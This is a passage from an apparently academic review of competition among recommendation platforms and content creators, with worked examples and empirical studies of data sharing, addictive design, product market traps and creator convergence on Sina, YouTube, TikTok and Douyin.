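The earlier example of a safe, familiar video and a risky new one fits this model with two changes. The new video is now equally likely to give everyone a benefit of 1 or 0, and each user visits twice. The familiar video still gives every user 0.6. On the first visit, the platform tests the new video with probability $x$, and on the second it shows whichever video looks better.

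For a lone user, the test lowers the expected benefit of the first visit by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.5. It raises the expected benefit of the second visit by 0.2, to 0.8, because the user then gets 1 if the new video is good and 0.6 if not. The best algorithm always runs the test, so $R(1) = 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3$. A platform that never ran it would give the user only 1.2 and would lose the user to a better rival.

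### How a large user base shelters a poor algorithm

Now suppose ten users share a platform. If the platform tests the new video on any of them, all ten benefit on their second visit. Each user's benefit is

$$1.2 - 0.1x + 0.2\left[1 - (1-x)^{10}\right],$$

which is highest at $x \approx 0.28$, where it equals $R(10) \approx 1.36$.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that with $N$ users, the benefit at any equilibrium lies between $R(1)$ and $R(N)$, and that every value in this range occurs at some equilibrium. They assume that extra data never makes an algorithm worse and that platforms can choose among algorithms of many qualities.

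The range arises because users follow the data. A platform with more users usually makes better recommendations, so everyone ends up on the same one. They all stay on platform 1 as long as

$$R_{A_1}(N) \ge R_{A_2}(1).$$

The left side is what a user gets on the platform that has everyone's data. The right side is what the same user would get as the only user of the rival. Platform 1 can therefore keep its users even if its rival's algorithm is better for any given number of users.

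| Chance of a test on the first visit | Benefit with ten users | Benefit for a lone user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 7.4% | 1.30 | 1.21 |
| 28% | 1.36 | 1.23 |
| 100% | 1.30 | 1.30 |

A platform with all ten users can keep them by testing the new video on 7.4% of first visits, although 28% would be better for them. A rival with the ideal algorithm for ten users would offer the first person to switch only 1.23. The established platform can also keep its users by testing the video on everyone, far more often than necessary. It cannot keep them by never testing, because a rival could then offer even a lone user 1.30.

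Rivalry thus guarantees users a minimum, and a monopolist that cared only about keeping its users could offer less. The level of that minimum depends on how much other people's data improves recommendations. If users care only about the current recommendation, the range shrinks to a single point, since other people's data arrives too late to matter. The result is therefore consistent with the finding of Aridor and colleagues that rivals stop exploring, because such impatient users want the greedy algorithm.

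The order of entry affects where in the range the market settles. If one platform opens first and gets everyone, a latecomer can win users only by offering a lone user more than each user gets when all $N$ are on the first platform. The first platform can therefore stay at the bottom of the range. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation could push quality higher, while extra revenue from content that users don't want could push it lower.

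The bad equilibria also depend on the pessimistic assumption that each platform judges an algorithm by the fewest users it could attract. A platform with a better algorithm therefore expects no user to switch first. An entrant that could persuade a whole group to switch at once would have more reason to improve. The model also excludes multihoming, which would let users try a new service without giving up the old one.

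### Sharing data between platforms

Making platforms share their data is an obvious way to stop a data advantage from protecting poor algorithms. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that sharing does this, but it also gives users a reason to avoid being experimented on and to benefit from experiments on other people.

Suppose both platforms in the example share their data and test at the ideal rate of 28%, which gives each user 1.36. One platform could stop testing and use its rival's results. The first user to switch to it would avoid being a test subject, and there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the other nine had tested the video. That user would get 1.39. More users would follow, and there would soon be too few tests. If nobody tested, everyone would get 1.20, and a platform that tested could attract users by offering 1.30.

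The equilibrium is between these extremes, where the cost of a test equals what a user can expect to gain from it:

$$0.1 = 0.2\,(1-x)^{9}.$$

The last factor is the probability that none of the other nine users runs the test. The solution is $x \approx 0.074$, about a quarter of the ideal rate. Each user gets 1.30, which is no more than a user would get alone, even though all ten share all their data.

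The loss is not always this large. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a symmetric equilibrium with shared data always gives users at least $R(1)$. In one setting, where test results are noisy and platforms also receive outside information, they show that users get strictly more than $R(1)$, the worst outcome with separate data, but less than $R(N)$, the best. A regulator would then have a reason to require sharing if it expected an entrenched platform to offer the minimum, but not if it could steer the market to a better equilibrium.

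### A rival that charges money

Rivalry may also help by giving users a choice between business models. Bhargava (2023), in *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging*, models a free platform that earns money from attention and a rival that charges a subscription and uses no addictive features. Both have content of quality $Q$. The benefit to user $x$ is

$$Q - \delta a (x - \kappa) \quad \text{on the free platform}, \qquad Q - p \quad \text{on the paid one},$$

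where $a$ is addictiveness, $p$ is the subscription price and $\delta$ measures how strongly users react to addictive design. Users are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those below $\kappa$ like a more addictive platform, perhaps because they lack self-control, and those above it dislike one. The free platform's revenue per user is proportional to $e^{-\lambda/a}$, which rises with addictiveness, and $\lambda$ measures how hard it is to turn addictive design into money.

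In an example with $\lambda = \delta = 1$, $\kappa = 0.2$ and $Q = 2$, a free platform without a rival sets $a = 2.5$, the highest level at which even the most averse user stays. When a paid rival enters at a price of 0.6, the free platform lowers $a$ to 1.5 and keeps 60% of users. The average benefit, measured by the formulas above, rises from 1.25 to 1.67. Users who like addictive design get slightly less by this measure, but if their liking reflects poor self-control, the change may be good for them too.

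Bhargava's formulas imply that competition makes the free platform less addictive only if $Q$ is greater than $\lambda\delta(1+\kappa)$ (1.2 in the example), although he states that it does so whenever content is good enough for the two platforms to compete. With $Q = 0.8$, the free platform would choose $a = 1.33$ on its own but $a = 1.5$ with a rival. The rival takes users whom the free platform could have kept by being less addictive, so the free platform relies more on those who like addictive features. Banchio and colleagues have a similar result in which an incumbent gives up on foresighted users, but in Bhargava's model the users who dislike addictive features can move to a service without them.

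The paid platform's position is weaker if people want to be where everyone else is, because the free platform starts with more users and network effects add to its lead. Bhargava therefore proposes a tax on the hours people spend on platforms, with the revenue returned to users as subscription vouchers. The paper describes the tax's expected effects but does not calculate them.

### Platforms that specialize in different users

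Platforms can also serve users better by specializing. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to work by Ginart and colleagues (2021) and Dean and colleagues (2022), who found that specialization can emerge when several systems run standard learning algorithms and users choose among them. Each system trains on the users it attracts, serves them better as a result, and attracts more users like them.

In the earlier example of 80 sports fans and 20 travel fans, suppose that a platform has to show all its users the same mix. If a share $m$ of the feed is travel, let the loss be $m^2$ for a sports fan and $(1-m)^2$ for a travel fan. One platform serving everyone does best with 20% travel, for an average loss of 0.16. If there are two platforms and their mixes differ even slightly at the start, sports fans choose the one with less travel and travel fans choose the other. Once both platforms have retrained,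 the loss is zero.

Habit weakens this process. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026), every user prefers one platform regardless of quality, and a parameter $\tau$ sets how much this preference matters. At $\tau = 0$ users always choose the platform that serves them best, and at $\tau = 1$ they ignore quality. Suppose half of the sports fans and half of the travel fans choose by habit, and these habitual users in each group split equally between the platforms. One platform then settles at 8% travel and the other at 43%. The average loss is 0.13, not much better than with a single platform.

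Real platforms personalize their feeds, so one platform can serve both sports and travel fans. Specialization between platforms matters more for features that are the same for every user, such as the format of videos or the rules on abuse. It also has a drawback, which *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* calls overspecialization. A platform that attracts one kind of user gets little data about other people and may never learn to serve them.

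### Whether users can tell which platform is better

All these arguments require users to notice when a rival is better, and software could help them do so. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, platforms can exaggerate the value of their items. The user's software compares the value a platform promised for each item with the value the user got, then reduces that platform's later claims by the exaggeration it found.

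If each platform always exaggerates by the same amount and the software relies only on its latest check, users are sure to do at least as well as on their original platform after

$$T \ge \frac{n}{G}$$

uses, where $n$ is the number of platforms and $G$ is the average gain from choosing among them with accurate information. With ten platforms and a gain of 0.2, this takes 50 uses. If exaggeration varies, users need more uses, and there may be no guarantee at all.

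Users can do badly in the meantime. Suppose the original platform's items are worth 0.5, one rival's are worth 1, and 18 others' are worth nothing, but all 20 platforms claim that their items have the maximum value. Over the first ten uses, the user gets at most 0.15 on average, compared with 0.5 from staying on the original platform. In the paper's tests on Amazon data, the software corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than on their original platform.

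### The cost of leaving when friends stay

People also join platforms to be with other people. In *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025), users who care most about network size tend to choose the larger platform, and the others choose the one with better content. A platform with worse content can therefore keep many of its users if it is larger.

Even people who dislike a platform may be worse off if they leave it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). The researchers asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A computer then drew a random offer, and students could take part only if it was at least as high as the amount they had asked for, so they gained nothing by exaggerating.

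The researchers repeated the question for a case where they had also offered every other participating student at the university money to quit. Finally, they asked users to choose between everyone's accounts staying active and all participants, including themselves, deactivating together. The average answers were:

| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
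| Quitting when others have offers to quit too | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| All participants quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Donaldson's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?* repeats the figures of $59 and $28 for TikTok, which come from an October 2023 version of the study.

The amount for quitting alone measures how much users value TikTok over being left out while others use it, and the amount for quitting together measures how much they value it over a campus where nobody uses it. The difference, about $79, estimates how much worse it is to be left out than to have no TikTok on campus. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay to have everyone quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap", in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist.

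Rival platforms did not remove the trap, since almost all of these students already used more than one. For them, a platform needs only to be better than being left out, a much lower standard than beating a rival. A platform can also keep them by making it worse not to use it. In a later policy paper, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) give the examples of TikTok hiding comments and X hiding full threads from people without accounts. They think it is not obvious that more separate platforms would help.

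### How far the student study can be trusted

A comparison with map apps makes some other explanations less likely. On average, students placed a positive value on keeping map apps, even when everyone on campus would have lost them together. If they simply disliked technology companies or wanted their friends to use phones less, they should have been willing to pay to get rid of map apps too. Among people who wanted to live without Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out as a reason they still used it. Among those who wanted to live without TikTok, 40% mentioned this fear and 33% mentioned addiction.

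The size of the effect is less certain. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and women made up 72% of active users in the final samples. The joint deactivation never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception by suggesting that the joint deactivation was likely. Instagram and map users put its chance at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely did not value Instagram more highly.

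In response to a simpler question, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with the 60% who would pay for a joint break. Many people may want a month off together without wanting the app to disappear. Among Instagram users, 57% preferred a world without that app.

Agreeing to leave together might not free people from the trap either. Students still wanted $39 to quit TikTok when others had offers to quit too, so if the rest of the campus left, many would be tempted to stay. The average amount they wanted turned negative only when the choice was for everyone to quit together, although a response in the World Happiness Report (2026) describes people's answers as flipping when others also give up the platforms.

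Donaldson describes a theory by Akerlof, Holden and Thornton of how such traps form. A few "instigators" join because they enjoy the attention, which makes staying away socially harder until "resistors" join too. Once the network is large, a tax equal to the harm each user does to others may not break it up, because one person's departure hardly changes its size.

### When users leave together

Rival platforms may be better alternatives when a whole group moves together. In January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues surveyed 900 young American TikTok users for *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025). They asked how much users would have to be paid to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat if TikTok stayed, if they alone left TikTok, and if the ban removed everyone from it.

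For each app, the table shows the percentage of people who valued it more than they would have if TikTok had stayed, minus the percentage who valued it less:

| App | After leaving TikTok alone | After a ban for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 | 48 |
| YouTube | 24 | 42 |
| Snapchat | About 0 | 15 |

When everyone had to leave an app, other apps became more attractive because friends and creators would move to them too. A follow-up survey suggested that creators mattered most for YouTube and friends for Snapchat. Studies that pay individuals to quit an app may therefore underestimate how well its rivals could replace it.

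The same researchers also report on a challenge in which more than 800 University of Chicago students limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they cut from these apps, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. Earlier studies of people quitting alone found increases of about one to four minutes. The challenge had no control group, and two of the researchers own shares in a company that organizes collective breaks from social media.

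These results support the optimistic view in one respect, since people can go elsewhere if they move as a group. But the students spent most of the time they saved on other social apps, so users who leave a platform together may end up on rivals with the same incentives.

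## Do creators converge on the same content?

If competition among creators serves users well, creators should spread out over topics roughly in proportion to audiences, at least where there are many creators or where broad appeal is hard to achieve. If rewarding engagement lowers quality, creators should adopt whatever wins engagement with the least effort. Both can happen at once, because creators can cover different topics with the same kind of headline. Moving toward popular topics can also help users if too few creators covered those topics before.

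Economists had the same worry about television. Sun and Zhu (2013), in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, give the example of two ad-funded broadcasters that both show sports because 70% of viewers want sports and only 30% want history. As in the sports and travel example, more competitors would make the smaller audience worth serving, so this theory gives little reason to expect millions of creators to make the same thing. The two best empirical studies of what creators do when money is at stake reach opposite conclusions.

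### Chinese bloggers after 2007

On 11 September 2007 the Chinese portal Sina, which ran the country's largest blogging service, announced that it would share advertising revenue with bloggers. It had never paid them before and had kept the plan secret. Participants received half of the revenue from their pages regardless of topic, at first about $0.69 per thousand advertisements shown. When the programme opened to everyone in April 2008, a blog needed 700 page views a week for four weeks to qualify.

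Sun and Zhu compared 4,200 bloggers who joined after that date with 26,974 who did not, using 4.4 million posts from May 2007 to January 2009. They counted a post as popular if it carried one of the 150 tags with the most page views that month. The average share of popular posts changed as follows:

| | Before the announcement | After the programme opened to all | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
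| Participants | 27.9% | 41.2% | +13.3 |
| Non-participants | 12.1% | 12.5% | +0.4 |

Comparing the two changes removes the effect of events that influenced everyone, such as the Sichuan earthquake of May 2008, but not the effect of self-selection, since bloggers who were about to chase a larger audience anyway had more reason to join. Following each blogger over time gave an estimate of 9.3 points. The estimate rose to 13.0 points when Sun and Zhu used only the part of participation that a blog's age and past posting frequency could predict. Older and busier blogs were more likely to qualify, and Sun and Zhu argue that neither trait directly affects the choice of topic.

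The data cannot prove that argument, but other checks support the result. Participants and non-participants had similar trends before the announcement. The result also held when software generated the tags from each post's text, so bloggers were not just attaching popular tags to the same material.

About half of the increase came from posts on the stock market, celebrities and sexually suggestive subjects. Measured quality also rose. Posts became longer, the average number of pictures in participants' posts rose from 0.4 to 2.4, and the percentage of readers who bookmarked a post rose about sixfold from a very low level. The clickbait model predicts roughly this combination of better-made posts and more sensational subjects, although the quality measures capture effort and appeal rather than accuracy.

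The shift does not by itself contradict the optimistic view. Popular posts made up 23% of all posts but drew 63% of page views, so the average popular post had nearly six times as many views as the average other post. In the model of Acharya and colleagues, creators divide among topics in proportion to audiences, so bloggers who start to care about views should move toward the popular tags. However, the ratio exaggerates the shortage of popular posts, because a tag only counted as popular if posts carrying it did well.

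The number of niche posts can also rise while their share falls. Participants posted more often once they could earn money. If a blogger goes from 20 posts a month with 28% on popular topics to 30 posts with 41% on popular topics, the number of posts on other topics rises from about 14 to 18. In slides on the same study, Sun reports that the amount and quality of niche content increased, and that the top contributors of niche content raised its share of their posts. On average, non-participants also moved slightly toward popular content rather than into niches that participants had left, especially those who started blogging after the announcement. Sun and Zhu therefore see an overall shift on the site toward popular topics, with an ambiguous effect on readers' welfare.

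The entry requirement may explain some of the change. Before correction for self-selection, participants whose blogs had been below the required traffic shifted by 14.8 points, compared with 7.3 for those already above it. But if bloggers had only wanted to qualify, the shift would have faded after they joined, and it did not.

### German YouTubers after 2015

Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, found that creators' content became less alike. YouTube let creators place only one ad break in a video shorter than ten minutes, and as many as they liked in a longer one. Few creators knew about this rule until November 2015, when a new editing tool made the option obvious.

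Kerkhof collected 1.35 million videos that 15,877 German YouTubers had uploaded between January 2013 and January 2017. All of them typically made videos shorter than ten minutes before the new tool appeared. The main comparison covers the 10,599 who carried advertising. A video counted as mainstream if one of its keywords was among the top 1% by views in its category that month.

About a quarter of these creators began to make noticeably more videos just over ten minutes long, which allowed them to add extra ad breaks. Comparing them directly with the others shows no effect on content, but this is misleading if the creators most motivated by money both lengthen their videos and pick mainstream topics. Kerkhof therefore looked at the length of each creator's earlier videos. Someone used to making nine-minute videos could pass ten minutes more easily than someone used to making three-minute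 ones, and had not chosen that length with the rule in mind.

Each additional minute of earlier length raised the chance of gaining the option by 2.9 percentage points and lowered the chance that a video was mainstream by 0.6 points. The effect of the option is the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{-0.006}{0.029} \approx -0.2.$$

This is a fall of about 20 percentage points from 45%. Kerkhof reports an effect of about the same size in the 2024 version, published in *The Economic Journal*.

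The division turns a small difference into a large one, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that earlier length affected later topics only through advertising. A month-by-month check supports this assumption. Earlier length had no clear relation to changes in content before November 2015, and an increasingly strong one afterwards. But longer videos may suit different subjects, and the design cannot fully separate the effect of length from that of the advertising breaks. The estimate also applies only to creators who crossed the threshold because it was easy for them to do so.

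The details are consistent with creators avoiding rivals. Creators with the option became about 20 percentage points less likely to use the keywords that most other creators used. Their comments came from a smaller group of people, which suggests that viewers switched channels less. They uploaded about two more videos a month but slightly fewer mainstream ones, so most of the change came from adding niche videos. Only channels with at least 1,000 subscribers changed their content, presumably because smaller ones had little extra revenue to gain.

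It is unclear whether viewers were happier. Likes fell about four percentage points, from 91% of all likes and dislikes, while views rose. People may have disliked the interruptions rather than the videos, and YouTube may have promoted videos that carried more advertising.

Keyword use across the platform as a whole became slightly more concentrated. Between the 15 months before the new tool and the 15 months after it, the number of distinct keywords on German channels nearly doubled, from 1.09 million to 2.10 million. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.848 to 0.862, where 0 would mean that every keyword appeared in equally many videos and a value close to 1 that a few keywords accounted for nearly all uses. One possible reason is that newcomers copied the most popular channels while established creators moved away from them.

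### Why both results may be right

The two kinds of advertising affected audiences differently. Sina's advertisements appeared in a small window in the corner of the screen and vanished within two or three seconds. Bloggers could not choose the advertisements, so they could earn more mainly by getting more page views. On YouTube, a break interrupts the video, and the creator decides how many breaks to allow. Kerkhof argues that viewers treat these breaks as a price. A creator whose viewers have many substitutes cannot show many breaks without losing them, and so has a reason to make something that few others make. Shops in the Hotelling model with prices can have the same reason to move apart.

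The earlier example with 80 sports fans, 20 travel fans and two creators can illustrate the reversal. If every video carries one advertisement, the incentives are the same as before, and both creators make sports content.

Now suppose the creators first pick their topics and then choose how many advertisements to run. Fans tolerate at most five, and they watch whichever video on their topic has the fewest. Two sports creators undercut each other until neither runs more than two, which leaves each with at most $40 \times 2 = 80$ advertisement views. A creator who moves to travel has no rival there and can run five, which gets $20 \times 5 = 100$ views, so one of them moves. The travel fans now have something to watch, but neither creator has a rival, so everyone sits through five advertisements and the added variety does not necessarily leave users better off.

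Other differences between the studies may also matter. Sina began paying people who had been blogging for free, while Kerkhof's creators already earned advertising revenue. Sun and Zhu ranked tags across the whole site, but Kerkhof ranked keywords within each category and would have missed creators moving from a small category to a large one.

A platform could test the explanation by randomly and independently varying creators' payment per view and their limit on advertising breaks, without changing how it ranks videos. If Kerkhof is right, higher payment per view with unobtrusive advertising would draw creators toward large audiences. A higher limit on breaks would push them toward topics with few substitutes, most strongly where their current topic is crowded and viewers dislike interruptions. The platform would also need to vary the rules for whole language communities, because creators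 with unchanged incentives might move into the topics that others leave.

### Longer videos on TikTok

Payment can also change the format of content without changing its subject much. In May 2023, TikTok's Creativity Program began paying eligible creators for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok* (Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales, 2025) compares random samples of about 10,000 American videos from the month before and the month after. The share of videos longer than a minute rose from 0.39% to 1.03%, and the median length from 13.4 to 14.7 seconds.

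The researchers also examined whether the money encouraged conspiracy theories. They used a separate collection of 1.5 million videos from 2021 to 2023, each at least a minute long, and identified conspiracy content by its hashtags. Its share of the videos peaked at 0.2% in the third quarter of 2021, then settled at around 0.1% and did not rise with the new programme. The estimated number of conspiracy videos still rose, to about 1,000 a month in 2023, because the total number of long videos was growing.

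The study by Corso and colleagues is weak evidence that paying creators does not change their topics. They describe their analysis as correlational, since it has no comparison group of creators unaffected by the programme. They found 1,363 conspiracy videos over three years, or fewer than 40 a month on average, so a modest change would be hard to detect. Identifying videos by hashtag also misses creators who avoid obvious labels. The study does not examine whether videos on other subjects became more or less alike.

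### How to measure similarity

Sun and Zhu, like Kerkhof, relied on tags and keywords, which are easy to collect and interpret. Official categories are too coarse for most purposes. YouTube has only 16, and *TubeCensus* (2026), a large index of channels and their subscriber counts over time, notes that they do not capture the communities that channels serve. Labels can also stay the same while the content behind them changes, as happened in one group of channels in a study of 157,000 videos from 150 channels, described in COSMOS's *The Role of YouTube Algorithms and Creator Patterns in Shaping Human Behavior*.

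For hashtags, a common measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that two videos share by the number of different tags they have between them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

A video tagged #football, #goals and #fyp and another tagged #japan, #food and #fyp share one tag out of five, so $J = 0.2$. But creators add #fyp only in the hope of reaching TikTok's "For You" page, and without it the similarity is zero. Corso and colleagues therefore gave less weight to very common hashtags when they searched for related ones. Such choices can decide the outcome. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier tests of how the app personalizes its feed and found that a different metric could lead to completely different findings.

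Embeddings avoid labels altogether. A neural network turns each item into a long list of numbers, so that items with similar content get similar lists, and researchers compare two lists $a$ and $b$ by the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) applies this technique to the picture and sound of TikTok videos. The scores depend on the network, so careful researchers try more than one. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), a study of Danish news, the scores from two networks had a correlation of 0.93.

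High similarity can mean that one creator copied another or that both covered the same subject independently. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) looks for near-copies on TikTok by comparing the wording of audio transcripts and matching compressed fingerprints of the images. These methods can catch a re-recorded script or a slightly edited clip.

An average over all pairs of items also mixes topic with style. Let $p_k$ be the share of items on topic $k$. The chance that two randomly chosen items share a topic is $C = \sum_k p_k^2$, and average similarity is

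$$\bar{S} = C\, s_{\text{same}} + (1-C)\, s_{\text{different}},$$

where $s_{\text{same}}$ and $s_{\text{different}}$ are the average similarities of pairs on the same topic and on different topics. Suppose that 80% of videos are about sports and 20% about travel, with $s_{\text{same}} = 0.6$ and $s_{\text{different}} = 0.2$. Average similarity is then 0.47. If the topics move to an even split while all creators adopt the same editing style, which raises the two values to 0.7 and 0.4, average similarity rises to 0.55. A researcher who looked only at topics would report specialization, and one who looked only at the average would report convergence.

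### Similarity over time in news, music and video

News headlines have changed in the way the pessimistic view predicts. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) traces the wording of English-language headlines over two decades. The study covered about 40 million headlines, according to the Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*. Headlines became longer and more negative, and they used more features of clickbait. The shift appeared across countries, political leanings, and outlets of high and low quality, although some of the features the researchers examined did not spread.

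Outlets could all become more negative and remain as far apart as before, so a common trend does not prove that headlines became more alike. The causes are also uncertain. The researchers mention more intense competition online, but also cheaper production and a general change in style.

Studies of music measure similarity more directly. *Semantic Homogenization in Italian Popular Music* (2026) compares song lyrics within each edition of an Italian festival, using embeddings and simpler comparisons of wording, and finds that they have grown more similar over the years. *Decoding Musical Evolution Through Network Science* (2025) finds that newer genres are simpler and more homogeneous than older ones, and that complexity has declined even in classical music and jazz. It suggests that easier composition and sharing contributed to the change, a much broader cause than recommendation algorithms.

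The Eurovision Song Contest is a useful comparison because no algorithm selects its songs for each listener. *Breaking the Code* (2025) shows that competing songs have moved steadily toward pop over the contest's history, while the winners followed a different path. Competitors can evidently converge without a recommender, even on a style that does not win. Such work will be difficult to extend because part of it relies on Spotify's scores for qualities such as "danceability". *Adopting State-of-the-Art Pretrained Audio Representations for Music Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that Spotify never disclosed the formulas and has recently withdrawn the scores.

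Video has the least long-run evidence, although recommendation matters most there. *Advertiser-friendly production?* (Rasskazova, 2025) studies the question using 34.9 million videos that 81,963 YouTube channels uploaded between 2016 and 2019. It tracks the number of videos, their length and their keywords around three advertiser boycotts, after which YouTube tightened its rules on which videos could earn money. The design suits studying how supply responds to payment rules, but the period ends before short vertical videos became widespread.

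### Separating algorithms from other causes

Even a well-measured rise in similarity can have several explanations. The simplest is a change in who is creating. Let $w_i$ be creator $i$'s share of all posts and $m_i$ the mainstream share of that creator's posts. The change in the overall mainstream share is

$$\Delta M = \sum_i w_i\, \Delta m_i + \sum_i m_i'\, \Delta w_i,$$

where $m_i'$ is the later value of $m_i$, and $\Delta m_i$ counts as zero for creators who join or leave. The first sum measures changes in what creators make, and the second measures changes in who makes it. Sun and Zhu isolated changes in behaviour by comparing each blogger with their own earlier posts. Researchers need a record of the same channels over many years to do this for YouTube, and *TubeCensus* could help to supply one.

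Goodreads shows how large the second effect can be. After the site began charging to run book giveaways, giveaways fell from about 3,000 a month to 1,000, the five biggest publishers' share rose from 12% to 30%, and the variety of genres dropped sharply, according to an article by one of the researchers in Univers, *Why monetisation of platforms like Spotify and Goodreads needs a diversity stress-test*. By these figures, the big publishers went from about 360 giveaways a month to 300, while everyone else went from 2,640 to 700. Variety could therefore have fallen that far even if no publisher changed the kinds of books it gave away.

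Common ownership has a similar effect in news. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) finds that news sites with the same owner cover more of the same events. Evidence from pairs of sites whose ownership changed suggests that this is not mainly because owners buy sites that are already alike. The paper also cites Garz and Ots (2025), who studied 108 Swedish newspapers and found that they published less local news and more shared material after mergers.

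Timing helps to identify imitation, because a copy must appear after the original. *Rewrite the News* (2026) matched sentences in one news agency's articles with sentences in material from other agencies and found 8,432 pairs. Removing articles published before the supposed source had arrived left 4,004. Studies that ignore timing may therefore mistake many coincidences for copying. On a platform, algorithms also influence imitation, because the ranking determines which successes other creators see. Creators may also bring a style from another platform.

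*The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) reports a field experiment in which a platform gave automatically generated video titles to only some creators, making the effect of a shared tool easier to isolate. Access to the titles spread viewing more evenly across videos and helped less skilled producers most. A shared tool therefore need not concentrate attention, although this result concerns what people watched, not how similar the videos were.

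To show that an algorithm causes convergence, a researcher needs a change in ranking or rewards that affects only some creators, while their tools and the fashions around them stay the same. Mummalaneni et al. (2026) ran an experiment with 4.9 million Twitter users that changed creators' chances of receiving engagement. Cong, Liu and Han (2025), in *When Connections Depress Contributions*, used a change in how a knowledge-sharing platform filtered content to study the volume, quality and diversity of contributions. Designs like these could show how much of any convergence in video comes from ranking if researchers used them to measure similarity over several years. The long-run studies of headlines and songs cannot show this because they have no group of creators unaffected by the algorithms.

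## What happens when creators work on several platforms?

*Multi-Platform Content Creation* (Ma, Gui and Kou, 2023) cites a survey in which 96% of creators used at least two platforms and 82% used four or more. What these creators make for one platform can depend on what another rewards. Yet the models of addictive and harmful platforms have no strategic creators, and most models of strategic creators have only one platform. The case with strategic creators and several platforms, $W(\text{adapt}, m)$ in the earlier notation, is closest to real markets, but researchers have studied it least.

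### Two platforms in the sports and travel example

When 80 sports fans and 20 travel fans share one platform, five creators are enough to serve everyone. Splitting the audience evenly between two platforms gives each one 40 sports fans and 10 travel fans. In this example, every user and creator uses only one platform, and creators choose both a platform and a topic.

All five creators now make sports content, three on one platform and two on the other. The three get about 13.3 views each and the two get 20 each. A travel video would reach only 10 people on either platform, so nobody makes one. A creator on the more crowded platform would not gain by moving, because it would be the third sports creator on the other platform too. This is the only equilibrium, apart from swapping the platforms or the creators. It leaves 20 users unserved, so the effect of the second platform, $W(\text{adapt},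 2) - W(\text{adapt}, 1)$, is $-20$. If both platforms had offered the same fixed stock of sports and travel videos, dividing the audience would not have made users worse off.

The loss disappears when there are more creators or when creators can post everywhere for free:

| Creators | One platform | Two platforms, each creator on one | Two platforms, free posting to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
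| 8 | 100 | 80 (a tie) | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The numbers are user welfare at the worst equilibrium. With single-homing creators, the second platform doubles the number of creators needed to serve everyone, because the travel fans on each platform need their own creator. If posting to both platforms is free, the five creators face the same choice as on a single platform, because a travel video reaches 10 people on each, or 20 in total.

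Suppose posting to a second platform takes extra work, such as re-editing a video and answering another set of comments, and that a creator counts this work as a loss of $c$ views. If $c$ is below 10, a travel creator gains by posting to both platforms and gets the equivalent of $20 - c$ views, which is more than 10. At least one creator then always prefers travel to an overcrowded sports market, and every equilibrium serves all 100 users. If $c$ is above 10, there is an equilibrium in which all five creators make sports content. The threshold equals the number of travel fans on the second platform, so the smallest audiences are the first to go unserved when cross-posting gets harder.

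Users can also avoid this loss by looking at both platforms, since a travel video on either one can then reach all 20 travel fans. The loss also disappears if all the travel fans gather on one platform while the sports fans remain evenly divided. A travel creator there gets 20 views, as many as each of the four sports creators. Rival platforms therefore do harm in this example only if they split a small audience that was barely large enough to support a creator.

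This illustrative example leaves out quality, gaming and any attempt by the platforms to attract users or creators from each other. But it shows that the effect of rivalry depends on how many creators multihome and at what cost, both of which researchers can measure.

### Creators who joined a second platform in China

The most detailed evidence comes from *Content Creator Multihoming and Attention Spillovers Across Platforms* (Rao, Dai and colleagues, 2026). They followed creators on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and RedNote, a lifestyle platform that began with photo posts and product reviews. Of 16,164 creators they drew at random from Douyin's marketplace for advertisers, 48% also had a RedNote account. This figure describes successful creators, because the marketplace requires a minimum number of followers and creators in the sample averaged at least two million.

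In an average month, 31% of these creators' Douyin posts also appeared on RedNote, and about two thirds of those went up on both platforms on the same day. The creators tended to copy posts that drew more likes than their others. In early 2022, Ma and colleagues interviewed 21 creators, who prioritized some platforms over others and tailored their content to each. Reposting evidently takes some effort, though usually much less than making a new video.

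To estimate the effect of joining RedNote, Rao and colleagues compared Douyin creators who joined between 2020 and 2022 with similar ones who joined later. They matched the two groups on followers, advertising prices and number of posts, and found no difference in trends beforehand. The outcomes on Douyin were:

| Outcome on Douyin | Baseline | Change after joining RedNote |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | – | +23.5% |
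| Likes per post | – | +25.4% |
| Posts per month | 6.4 | +2.2 |
| Sponsored posts per month | 0.48 | +0.29 |
| Similarity to the creator's own early topics | 0.502 | −0.030 |
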